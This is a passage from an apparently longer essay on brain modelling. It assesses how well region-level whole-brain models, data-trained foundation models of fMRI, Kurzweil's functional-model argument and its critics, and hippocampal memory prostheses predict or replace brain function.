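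All of these models also leave out which cells are connected and which cells fire. The 10,000-neuron circuit has about 5 million connections, but the population equations keep only the average number of inputs per cell, so randomly rewiring the circuit with the same averages would not change the equations. If 300 of the 8,000 excitatory cells fire within a bin, the model's state is the same whichever 300 they are. The models therefore lose anything a person has learned that depends on particular connections or cells.

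Connection strengths are also fixed in the 68-region model, so it cannot learn through plasticity. Helson, Tanré and Veltz developed mean-field equations with plasticity for a network of simple on-off neurons, in which synapses change according to the timing of spikes. The equations follow representative neurons and the distribution of their incoming connection strengths rather than each synapse. Nobody has yet extended them to realistic neurons in connected brain regions, and even then they would record how many synapses had become strong but not which ones.

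## What have region-level models of the whole brain predicted correctly?

Region-level models have reproduced how activity in different areas rises and falls together, the slow waves of sleep and anaesthesia, and, for some patients, where epileptic seizures begin. A newer kind of model learns from recordings how a brain responds to films or speech, without using population equations. Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others, because a modeller can tune parameters until the output resembles a particular recording. A correct prediction counts for more if it concerns a person, stimulus or surgery that played no part in the tuning.

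### Correlations between regions at rest

Modellers usually test a whole-brain model against fMRI scans of people lying still without a task. They correlate the signals from each pair of regions over several minutes, which gives 2,278 correlations for a model of 68 regions. The model does well if its simulated signals have similar correlations. This is harder than copying the connectome, because two regions with no direct tract between them can still be correlated through other regions. But the model does not have to match the signal at any particular moment, and could hardly do so when random noise drives its fluctuations.

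The largest recent study of this kind covers 6,986 people aged 18 to 100 from 16 countries. Rubén Herzog, Agustín Ibáñez and their colleagues built a separate model for each person, as dnoticias.pt reported in *Cientistas criam 7 mil cérebros digitais 'gémeos' para investigar a mente humana* (2026). Each model has 90 regions with excitatory and inhibitory populations of neurons, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. The researchers adjusted each model until its simulated signals closely matched the person's resting scan. Of the participants, 5,063 were healthy, and the rest had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or frontotemporal degeneration, a form of dementia.

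Researchers compared personal models with group models for 2,018 participants. The personal models matched the recorded activity 12% better on average, and did better for all but 19 people. The advantage remained when the researchers kept the original structural connections instead of optimising them. Some advantage is to be expected, though, because each personal model was tuned to that person's scan.

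A comparison with grey matter is more informative, because those measurements were not used in the fitting. In over 90% of the 6,017 people with suitable data, regions with more grey matter tended to have higher values of the model's excitability parameters. The average correlation was 0.266, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance, so the parameters seem to capture something real about the tissue, but not much. The study also found that people with frontotemporal degeneration deviated most from the healthy pattern. It did not test whether the models can forecast who will develop dementia.

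### Many mechanisms, one signal

Even a perfect fit to such correlations would leave the mechanism open. Suppose that the signals of regions A and B each have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. At least three models explain this equally well:

- A drives B, so that *B* = 0.5*A* + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.75.
- B drives A, by the same equation with the letters exchanged.
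- A third region, C, also with a variance of 1, drives both, so that *A* and *B* each equal 0.71*C* plus separate noise with a variance of 0.5.

A scan of A and B at rest cannot distinguish these models. Knowing which region became active first might help, but blood flow usually responds too slowly to reveal a lead of a few milliseconds. Diffusion imaging helps only a little, because it can show a tract between two regions but not the direction in which signals travel. The ambiguity is greater within a region, because many firing patterns have the same average.

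An intervention can tell the three models apart. If an experimenter silences A, the model in which A drives B predicts that the variance of B will fall from 1 to 0.75, while the other two predict no change. Correctly predicting the effect of a drug, a stimulus or an operation is therefore a harder test for a model than matching a resting scan.

### Waking, sleep and anaesthesia

Changes of brain state offer a test closer to an intervention. By changing a few parameters for synapses and adaptation, Sacha and colleagues can make their 68-region model produce activity like that of a brain that is awake, anaesthetised or in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. Bossard and colleagues list the features that matter in such comparisons, including slow waves, the brain's responsiveness to stimulation, the complexity of its response, and how closely its correlated activity follows the connectome.

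The model's success is that one set of equations can produce several states, which a fit to a single resting scan would not have shown. But this success is qualitative. The modellers strengthened adaptation as well as changing the synapses, so they did not predict the slow waves from the drugs' effects on receptors alone. Strong adaptation could plausibly cause slow waves itself, because it makes active cells fall silent, then recover and start again. A brain could also reach a similar rhythm in other ways, and Bossard and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale agreement does not identify a unique molecular cause.

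In 2026, Dalla Porta and colleagues used The Virtual Brain to give each of 68 regions its own density of muscarinic receptors, one of the types through which acetylcholine acts. Acetylcholine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that alters the responses of many neurons. The team simulated states ranging from wakefulness to sleep. According to *New brain model suggests how regional chemistry shapes large-scale neural activity*, from the European research infrastructure EBRAINS, activity was better coordinated between regions, and information flowed better, than in a model with identical regions.

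This comparison is between two models, so it shows what differences in receptors can do, but not necessarily what they do in a living brain. Another result can be compared more directly with real brains. Slow, sleep-like waves appeared in some regions while the rest of the simulated cortex stayed awake. Researchers have seen such local waves in people during lapses of attention, after sleep loss and around brain injuries. The modellers had not tuned the model to produce these waves, so they are better evidence than a feature it was tuned to match.

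### Finding the source of epileptic seizures

The most demanding test so far concerns epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the tissue where a patient's seizures start, called the epileptogenic zone. About 40% of these patients still have seizures afterwards, a figure that has barely improved in 50 years, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. Surgery fails partly because doctors locate the zone with implanted electrodes, which reach only a few places in the brain.

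The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) is a region-level model meant to fill the gaps in electrode recordings. It starts with a network of regions built from the patient's own brain images. A statistical procedure then searches for parameter values, including how prone each region is to seizures, that reproduce the seizures the electrodes recorded. The regions most likely to start a seizure form the model's estimate of the epileptogenic zone. Its developers can also simulate surgery by removing regions from the model and running it again.

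The first test of VEP used the records of 53 patients. Its precision was 0.6, meaning that 60% of the regions it picked out were also in the zone that clinicians had identified, and many of the others were close by. This figure is hard to interpret because the clinicians' judgement was the standard, and clinicians are often wrong. If the model had found a source that they missed, this would have counted as an error.

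Surgical outcomes provide a better standard. For 25 patients who had surgery, the developers calculated the share of the model's chosen regions that surgeons had left in place. It averaged 2.8% among patients whose seizures stopped and 40.7% among those whose seizures continued. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* suggests the second figure is higher because many of the remaining regions were causing seizures. This large gap could have other explanations. Surgeons who remove more tissue will remove more of the model's regions whether or not the model is right, and patients with widespread disease may be harder both to model and to cure. These possibilities are difficult to separate with only 25 patients.

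The EPINOV trial should provide a fairer test. Its registry entry on Veeva's trial site, *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using Virtual Epileptic Patient software*, describes 356 participants aged 12 to 65 with drug-resistant focal epilepsy. The trial recruits them at 11 French centres and randomly assigns them to surgical planning with or without the model's results. Everyone involved knows who is in which group.

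The trial has not yet shown whether VEP improves outcomes. At a meeting in 2025, the researchers presented two cases. In one, the model indicated that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end by late 2026, with the analysis to follow. Even if the results are good, the commercial version will need further clinical validation before hospitals can adopt it.

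If a regional model correctly predicted seizures in one particular brain, that would be a useful prediction, but seizures are an unusually favourable case. Large populations of cells fire together during a seizure, so a region's average activity describes most of what is happening. Recalling a name may depend on which few cells fire, and the average would not show that.

### Learning the response directly from recordings

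The models discussed so far start from a theory of how populations behave, but researchers can also start from data. They show people or animals many stimuli, record the responses, and train an artificial neural network to predict the response from the stimulus. Building the network doesn't require a connectome or equations for cells. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

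In April 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published an influential model of the mouse visual cortex, based on recordings from about 135,000 neurons. It predicts the activity of single neurons, so it is not a region-level model, but like one it does not simulate the workings of cells. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that it generalises to new mice and predicts responses to new stimuli. According to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, the model was trained on 900 minutes of recordings and can also predict a neuron's type and location. This suggests that learning to predict activity can reveal other facts about cells. However, the model learned from recordings of individual cells, which human brain scans do not provide.

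*Why neural foundation models work*, in The Transmitter, uses an analogy with language to explain why a model trained on some brains might work on others. Writers differ, but they share an alphabet and a grammar, and neural activity may likewise have elements common to many brains.

For humans, the most ambitious published model is probably TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta introduced in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). It uses existing AI models to turn a film's images, sound and words into lists of numbers, then converts these into a predicted fMRI signal across the cortex and several deeper structures. The researchers trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and kept 666 hours from 695 other people for testing.

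One test compared the model's predictions for new people with a whole group's average response to the same film or story. The correlation was near 0.4 in the dataset with the clearest signal, which came from 176 people in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. That corresponds to about 16% of the variance in the group's average signal, and the correlation was twice that between a typical participant's scan and the group average. A single scan contains noise and personal quirks that are absent from the average, so this comparison does not show that the model describes a person's brain better than a scan does.

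Predicting an individual's brain activity requires some data from that person. After further training on at most an hour of scans from each new person, TRIBE v2 was two to four times as accurate as a simpler linear model trained on that person's data alone. Its accuracy rose as the researchers added training data and showed no sign of levelling off. Its predictions were two to three times less accurate for structures below the cortex than for the cortex.

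The researchers then repeated classic experiments on the model. They showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters for one second each, and compared the predicted activity with real results. The model correctly identified the area known to respond to each category. It also predicted that sentences would engage the left hemisphere more strongly than lists of words do. These are good tests because brief, isolated pictures are very unlike the films in the training data. But the answers were already known, and the model's developers told IBM for its article *The brain in the machine* that new predictions still need to be checked by experiment.

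Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, later trained a model about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2 on six people who watched episodes of *Friends*. They tested it on 324 others who listened to stories, and it predicted the group's responses in hearing and language areas more accurately than TRIBE v2. TRIBE v2 also handles images, so the comparison covered only part of its range.

RABBiT's equation makes clear what it learns about a person. For each region, the predicted response of person *s* is

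*ŷ*ₛ = *π*(*z*)*Φ* + *ρ*(*z*)*Δ*ₛ

where *z* summarises the recent speech. *Φ* holds 100 patterns of response that everyone shares, and *Δ*ₛ holds 15 patterns that describe how this person departs from them. The functions *π* and *ρ* set how strongly each pattern contributes at a given moment. For a stranger, the model uses the average *Δ* of its six training participants. Ten minutes of the stranger's own scans are enough to adjust the personal part, and the model then clearly outperforms a standard linear model fitted to the same ten minutes.

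The gains were largest in higher language areas, where people differ most. So with only 15 patterns, these models capture individual differences in how the cortex tends to respond to speech. The patterns would not reveal what a person remembers of the story.

### Stanford's plan for a digital twin

Stanford University is betting that far more data will produce a far better model. Its Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November 2026, aims to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, as reported in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, against an average of 18 for the people on whom Meta trained TRIBE v2. Private donors are paying, and Stanford has not disclosed how much. (Meta funds a separate "Digital Brain Project", which gives nine research groups $500,000 each to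 collect similar data, according to the Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026), which coordinates it.)

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to combine two kinds of brain recording. FMRI at 7 tesla locates activity to about a millimetre but is slow. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. The researchers plan ten rounds of experiments, each adding a domain of mental function. The first combines films and sounds with tasks involving attention, memory and language. They plan to test the model on conditions it was not trained on and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models.

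The Stanford researchers also hope to predict the effects of interventions. One of them, Daniel Yamins, wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state (Chan 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). This would be much more valuable than a better correlation with scans. However, training on undisturbed brains may not be enough, for the same reason that a resting scan cannot show whether A drives B.

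The boldest part of the plan is the institute's "super-resolution hypothesis". It proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will capture brain activity in finer detail than either recording provides, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. More constraints rule out more mechanisms, and the mouse model shows that a network can learn some things it was never trained to predict. But the model could not distinguish between two patterns of cellular activity that produce the same recordings and behaviour. An obvious test would be to compare the model's predictions with electrode recordings from surgical patients.

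None of this has been done yet. In November 2026 the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants, and The Transmitter noted that questions remained about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. The term "digital twin" also overstates what the project would produce. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves the term for a model of one specific person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. A model trained on 100 people would not meet that definition, though it could become the starting point for such a twin.

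### Prediction, explanation and ability

Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in November 2026, along with whether an explanation requires modelling the body too (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, was sceptical earlier that year, saying that "you can't explain one black box with another black box" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026).

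Artificial networks may still be useful for studying the brain, because researchers can inspect the inside of a network, alter it and rerun it as often as they like, which they cannot do with a person. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain but proposes studying them much as biologists study mice. Experiments would then have to test whether the findings carry over to brains.

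A model can help explain the brain without having the brain's abilities. TRIBE v2 can predict how the cortex will respond to a sentence, but it outputs a map of blood oxygen and cannot answer a question about the sentence. It also doesn't learn from what it is shown. If it is given the same film clip a week later, it will make the same prediction, whereas a person may remember the ending and respond differently. The resting-state models do even less, since they receive no stimulus.

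Bossard and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity it is meant to explain, and not simply on how much detail it contains. A model may get every individual spike wrong and still predict the population average correctly, while a more detailed model may get that average wrong. A regional model could be adequate for a surgeon who needs to know where seizures start, even if it doesn't explain memory. By the same standard, someone who claims that a regional model can remember or reason has to test it on those abilities, not just show that its activity correlates with brain scans.

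## Can a brain region be replaced by a model of what it computes?

Instead of averaging over a region's cells, a modeller can work out what the region does with its inputs, then write a program that does the same job by any convenient method. The program doesn't have to resemble a population of neurons internally. But because it must produce the region's useful output, not just a predicted scan, it has a better chance of remembering or reasoning.

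The case for assembling a human-like mind from such programs needs four premises:

1. Each region performs a function that one can define without mentioning its cells.
2. Researchers can discover this function from the region's inputs and outputs and from general principles.
3. A program can perform the function with far less computation than a simulation of the cells would take.
4. Programs for all the regions, joined as the regions are, would have human abilities.

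The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that a brain region is simpler in design than a neuron. He compared this to electronics, where describing the physics of one transistor takes complicated equations, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He also pointed to experimental devices that measure blood glucose and release insulin, doing one of the pancreas's jobs without simulating its cells.

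Kurzweil thought functional models would be enough to recreate the general human abilities of pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. But he wrote that copying a particular person might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. Showing that functional models lose a person's memories would therefore not refute his claim.

In both of his comparisons, though, people already knew the function. An engineer designed the circuit to multiply, and the designers of the insulin device chose to replace only one function of the pancreas, which also makes digestive enzymes.

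A model that replaces a brain region needs a rule that gives the region's output for any input, which a label such as "recognises faces" does not provide. If the region learns, the model also needs a second rule for how experience changes the first. Modelling a region is fairly easy when past experience hardly affects its output, but the output of a region that stores memories may depend mostly on what it has stored.

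### A model of hearing and a cerebellum that learns

Kurzweil's best example is software by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts and his colleagues that models a large part of the human auditory system. It reproduces the transformation each region performs instead of simulating the region's neurons. It starts with the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies, and continues through the brainstem along five parallel paths. One brainstem region, the medial superior olive, compares the times at which a sound reaches the two ears. A sound from the right reaches the right ear a fraction of a millisecond before the left. A program can measure this delay without simulating any neurons, by shifting one ear's signal until it best matches the other's.

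The software ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. According to Kurzweil, it matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. For example, it was more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and it reproduced masking, in which one sound hides another. It could also pick out one speaker from background sounds, which automated speech recognition had not managed before. Kurzweil describes these results only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how close the match was, but they are still decent evidence that a program can perform the functions of some brain regions without simulating their cells.

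The early auditory regions are unusually favourable cases, however, because an experimenter can choose exactly what sound enters the ear and the purpose of locating a sound is obvious. Watts argued that modelling has to begin at the senses, where researchers understand the system well, and work inwards. The inner regions were much less accessible. By Kurzweil's account, researchers in 2005 had preliminary models of two visual areas, had 36 others still to investigate, and understood the cerebral cortex least of all.

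His other main example is a simulation of part of the cerebellum by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues at the University of Texas. They tested it on a standard learning experiment. An experimenter plays a tone and blows a puff of air at a person's eye, which makes the eyelid close. After 100 to 200 such pairings, the person blinks at the tone alone, but stops responding if the tone keeps coming without the puff. After the researchers tuned various parameters, the simulation learned and unlearned the response roughly as people and animals do. Removing parts of the simulation had effects similar to those of real damage in rabbits.

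The simulation is impressive, but it included more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, so it isn't evidence that a region can be simulated without simulating its cells. Kurzweil contrasts it with Watts's model for that reason. He also notes that simulations of regions that store memories and skills in individual neurons and connections do use detailed cellular models, but he treats these regions as an exception. If much of the cortex also stores what it learns in this way, the exception could cover most distinctively human abilities.

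### Is a functional model a thousand times cheaper?

Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed for a functional model of the whole brain in three ways, each time by scaling up from the computing power needed for one part. He then estimated how much would be needed to simulate the detailed behaviour of every connection. The table gives his figures in calculations per second.

| Starting point | Cost of the part | Scaling | Whole brain |
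|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection in the retina, as analysed by the roboticist Hans Moravec | 10⁹ | The brain is 75,000 times heavier than this tissue | 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds, as estimated by Watts | 10¹¹ | The regions involved contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| The Texas cerebellum simulation | 10⁸ for 10⁴ neurons | 10¹¹ neurons in the brain | 10¹⁵ |
| Detailed simulation of every connection | 1,000 per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ connections, each active up to 200 times a second | 10¹⁹ |

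To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ as his working figure for a functional model, a thousandth of the computation needed for the detailed simulation. He took the rough agreement between his three estimates as support for them. But two of them extrapolate from early stages of sensory processing by assuming that the rest of the brain needs about the same amount of computation per gram or per neuron, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

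The cerebellum estimate comes from a cellular simulation, so it is little help in estimating how much computation a model without cells would need. It is also probably too low. The simulated neurons had about 30 synapses each, whereas Kurzweil assumed about 1,000 connections per neuron elsewhere in his calculations. If computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses, the simulation used about 330 calculations per second for each synapse. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

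The thousandfold saving is also less relevant to regions than it looks. Kurzweil estimates that the brain's connections handle about 10¹⁶ events per second, so a computer with the capacity he allots to functional simulation could perform one calculation for every synaptic event. The reduction from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁶ comes from omitting the detailed arithmetic inside neurons, and a model of simple point neurons makes much the same saving. Functional models would clearly need less computation than simple cellular ones only if his lower estimates, around 10¹⁴, were right.

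Kurzweil made a similar comparison for memory. A chess master knows about 100,000 board positions, and he took 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge as typical of expertise in one field. If that is 1% of everything a person knows, the total is 10 million chunks. At a million bits each, a functional model would need 10¹³ bits. Storing the details of every connection would take 10¹⁸ bits, or 100,000 times as much. The lower figure assumes that a person's knowledge divides into separate items that a program could store in its own format, which is close to assuming that the functional approach works.

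Kurzweil said that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. A functional model may well need little computing power to run, but its builders must first find out what it should compute.

### What the size of the genome shows

Kurzweil used the size of the human genome to argue that finding the functions would be manageable. The genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, much of it repetitive. He estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes, slightly more than half of which describes the brain. He concluded that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple. He accepted that experience later increases the brain's information about a billionfold, but thought that researchers could work out the general design without capturing all of that.

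In 2010, the press reported on a talk in which Kurzweil equated the brain's share of the genome with a million lines of code. In response, the biologist P. Z. Myers argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome does not contain a design for the brain. He argued that it supplies molecular tools, and that the brain emerges as cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes on Kurzweil's reckoning. RHEB helps regulate cell growth by interacting with other proteins, which researchers learned from experiments because they could not calculate it from the sequence.

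Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome's size to put an upper limit on how complex the brain could be before it interacts with the world, and had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He added that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it if the process keeps adding information. For example, one cannot tell how complex a processor's software is by counting its transistors. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements but said that the differences between them matter. He argued that a brain whose pyramidal neurons were all identical would not work even as a generic human brain, let alone as a copy of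 Kurzweil's.

*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a commentary on the exchange, found Myers too harsh but agreed with his main point. It objected that there is no brain "prior to its interaction with the environment". The visual cortex, for instance, needs visual input to organise itself properly.

Both men agreed that researchers have to study the brain itself. Kurzweil's limit seems defensible if stated carefully. A full description of a brain need not be longer than the combined descriptions of the genome, the cellular machinery that reads it, the relevant physics and everything the environment contributes. But a short description can be very hard to find. A few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi, yet someone shown a stretch from the middle would struggle to guess the code.

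A bigger problem for anyone who wants to model regions without simulating cells is that the genome does not contain a compact list of what each region computes. It compactly describes proteins and how cells grow, so turning it into a brain would mean simulating development in molecular detail. The repetition of modules does not supply the list either. A memory chip repeats the same tiny circuit billions of times, which makes it easy to understand how the chip stores data, but not which data it holds. Kurzweil's argument does make it plausible that the brain's innate rules for learning are simple compared with what people learn. That would help someone build a machine that learns, but not write down the finished functions of an adult brain.

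### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in their 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that the software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that scientists would understand the brain in time for Kurzweil's forecast of 2045.

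The reason Allen and Greaves gave was the "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. According to a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution and the environment have refined every structure in the brain individually. Allen and Greaves also thought that breakthroughs come irregularly, so faster computers and scanners would not produce steadily faster understanding.

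In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book, and denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said researchers must learn how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect, then use the methods they discover to guide the design of AI.

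Allen's reading has some basis in Kurzweil's earlier work. Kurzweil (2000) described a scenario in which engineers copy a scanned brain into a computer, understanding its local processes but not necessarily the global one. Such copying would partly avoid the complexity brake because it needs less theory than a functional model does. By rejecting this bottom-up approach, Kurzweil made his position more vulnerable to that objection.

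Kurzweil then had to show that this understanding was within reach, so he pointed again to the size of the genome and the repetition of circuits. He repeated the argument in a later book, this time citing pattern-recognising circuits that recur perhaps 300 million times, and the science writer Ridley found it persuasive. The argument is a partial answer at best. If the circuits share one learning method, researchers may need to understand that method only once, which would weaken the claim that evolution refined every structure separately. But they would still not know what each circuit has learned to do, or how the circuits work together.

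The complexity brake is a claim about the speed of progress, so the argument between Allen and Kurzweil could not settle whether functional models are possible. Fifteen years later, neuroscientists still don't agree on what most cortical regions compute, which supports Allen and Greaves's view that the brain is hard to understand. However, an extract in *Existential risk from AI* shows that they also thought nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. That now looks mistaken, because large language models have overtaken people at many cognitive tasks even though their developers had no such understanding. The difficulty of decoding the brain's regions is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build capable machines.

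### Treating a region as a black box

Engineers use system identification to find a part's function without understanding its mechanism. They record the part's inputs and outputs, then fit equations that calculate the outputs from the inputs. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", recommended this method in an interview with Muehlhauser. He criticised Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, to which he had contributed, for concentrating on scanning the brain's structure without explicitly addressing how to identify what each part does.

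The modeller first has to decide which signals the replacement must reproduce. Koene's example is an unknown component in a digital circuit. Its useful signals are ones and zeros, represented by voltages above and below a threshold. The component also gives off heat, but a replacement doesn't need to copy that. Koene thought that for the brain, the timing and patterns of spikes may often be enough. Spikes carry information from the senses and drive the muscles, and their relative timing affects which synapses grow stronger.

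He also argued that the brain keeps its activity predictable by sending spikes in bursts, coordinating them with rhythms and using groups of cells with overlapping roles, so that regions can communicate reliably. If he is right, the signals between regions may be easier to describe than the activity inside them, as the functional approach requires. But he had what he called "strictly a hunch" that the right level of detail would vary, and that in some places a good emulation might have to distinguish between, for example, types of synaptic receptor.

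A model of a brain region could be wrong without anyone noticing if it leaves out a signal the region responds to. For example, if a modeller records only spikes but the region also responds to a neuromodulator, the model may work perfectly in the laboratory and fail when the person is tired or frightened. Tests will reveal the error only if they happen to vary the missing signal.

Even with the right signals, nobody can test every input. Suppose a small box receives signals from 30 neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent at a given instant. There are 2³⁰ possible patterns, or about a billion, and testing them at ten per second would take more than three years. If the response also depends on the pattern just before, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and testing them at the same rate would take nearly four billion years.

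Modellers therefore have to assume that the function has a simple form. If only single neurons and pairs have effects, 30 inputs give 465 effects to estimate, which is manageable, but the model will miss anything that depends on a particular combination of, say, five cells. The model also describes the region only as it was during the recording. To replace a region that learns, a modeller has to identify the rule by which its function changes, which takes recordings from before, during and after learning.

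Koene proposed a direct test of the idea. Researchers would divide a piece of tissue into small subsystems, identify the function of each, and check whether the reassembled functions reproduce what the tissue does. He suggested starting with something like the retina, and cited Theodore Berger's work on the hippocampus as a small-scale proof of principle.

### A memory prosthesis for the hippocampus

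The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. One of its areas, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. For more than two decades, Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have tried to predict CA1's activity from CA3's, so that a device can supply CA1's signals when the natural ones are weak or missing. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes this as re-encoding upstream brain signals into downstream ones. Building such a device is harder than connecting a brain to a camera or a robotic arm, because its input and output are both internal brain signals whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

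The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model described in *Memory Prosthesis* predicts the spikes of many CA1 neurons from the spikes of many CA3 neurons. It has five components for each output neuron. The first converts incoming spikes into a synaptic potential, *u*, and the second converts the neuron's own earlier spikes into an after-potential, *a*. The third is a noise term that represents influences the model doesn't include. The fourth adds these to give the neuron's total potential, *w* = *u* + *a* + noise. The fifth is a threshold, and the model produces a spike whenever *w* reaches it.

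The fitting concentrates on *u*. For one input neuron, with *x* equal to 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, the basic form is

*u*(*t*) = Σ *k*₁(*τ*) *x*(*t* − *τ*) + Σ *k*₂(*τ*₁, *τ*₂) *x*(*t* − *τ*₁) *x*(*t* − *τ*₂)

where the sums run over the recent past. The curve *k*₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived *τ* milliseconds ago. The surface *k*₂ gives the additional effect of two spikes with particular timings. This expansion into single, paired and higher-order effects is called a Volterra series. Suppose that two recent spikes contribute 0.4 each and the threshold is 1. Without the paired term the neuron stays silent at 0.8, but if *k*₂ adds 0.3 for spikes so close together, it fires.

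The full model adds such terms for every input neuron, which creates many parameters. The team describes each curve with a few standard shapes and sets unimportant connections to zero. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, removing these connections cut the number of parameters about tenfold without loss of accuracy. In eight patients with epilepsy, the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in data it had not been fitted to.

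The most dramatic result came from rats that had learned a memory task. Researchers chemically disabled the link between CA3 and CA1, and the rats succeeded less than 50% of the time. When the device supplied the missing signals, they succeeded over 90% of the time. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that stimulation patterns from trained rats also improved the performance of rats that had no experience of the task's delays. Different rats may use partly similar codes, or the stimulation may help the hippocampus store information in general. In the second case, the device would be less a replacement for CA1 and more an aid to it.

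### What happened in the human trials

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reported on 25 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. In each of 100 to 150 trials, a patient saw a picture, waited, and then tried to pick it out from two to eight pictures. At least 15 minutes after the session, the patients rated how familiar various pictures were, which tested longer-lasting memory.

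The researchers recorded from each patient's hippocampus in one session, fitted a model for that patient, and stimulated the hippocampus in a later session while the patient looked at a picture to be remembered. Patients received patterns from the MIMO model, a memory decoding model, or both. The memory decoding model learns how a patient's spikes differ between categories of picture, such as animals and vehicles. A third of the trials used a pattern that suited the picture, a third used a random pattern or one for the wrong category, and a third had no stimulation. The table gives the average share of pictures that patients later recognised, with the results of both models combined.

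| History of head injury | Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or mild to moderate | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

Roeder and colleagues concluded that stimulation helped people with a previous brain injury more than the others. The combined figures do not show this, since all three groups gained about 10 percentage points over trials without stimulation. The wrong pattern did harm injured patients more, though the groups were small. The gap between matching and non-matching patterns was about 20 points after traumatic brain injury and 9 points without a head injury. The researchers also left pictures of buildings out of the decoding model's results because stimulation consistently worsened performance on them. They argued that the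 category was badly defined, but excluding it after seeing the results makes the average look better.

A later study that targeted specific categories, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, found more mixed effects. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving in roughly 15% and worsening in roughly 8%. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes current memory prostheses as "still largely exploratory".

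### Why it predicts spikes and only assists the region

The comparison with random stimulation is the most relevant result for region-level models. The 2026 review of hippocampal prosthetics reports that patterns from the MIMO model worked significantly better than random patterns of equal strength and frequency, so the memory benefit depended on when and where the pulses arrived. A model that keeps only the average activity of the hippocampus could not distinguish the two kinds of pattern, because their averages are the same.

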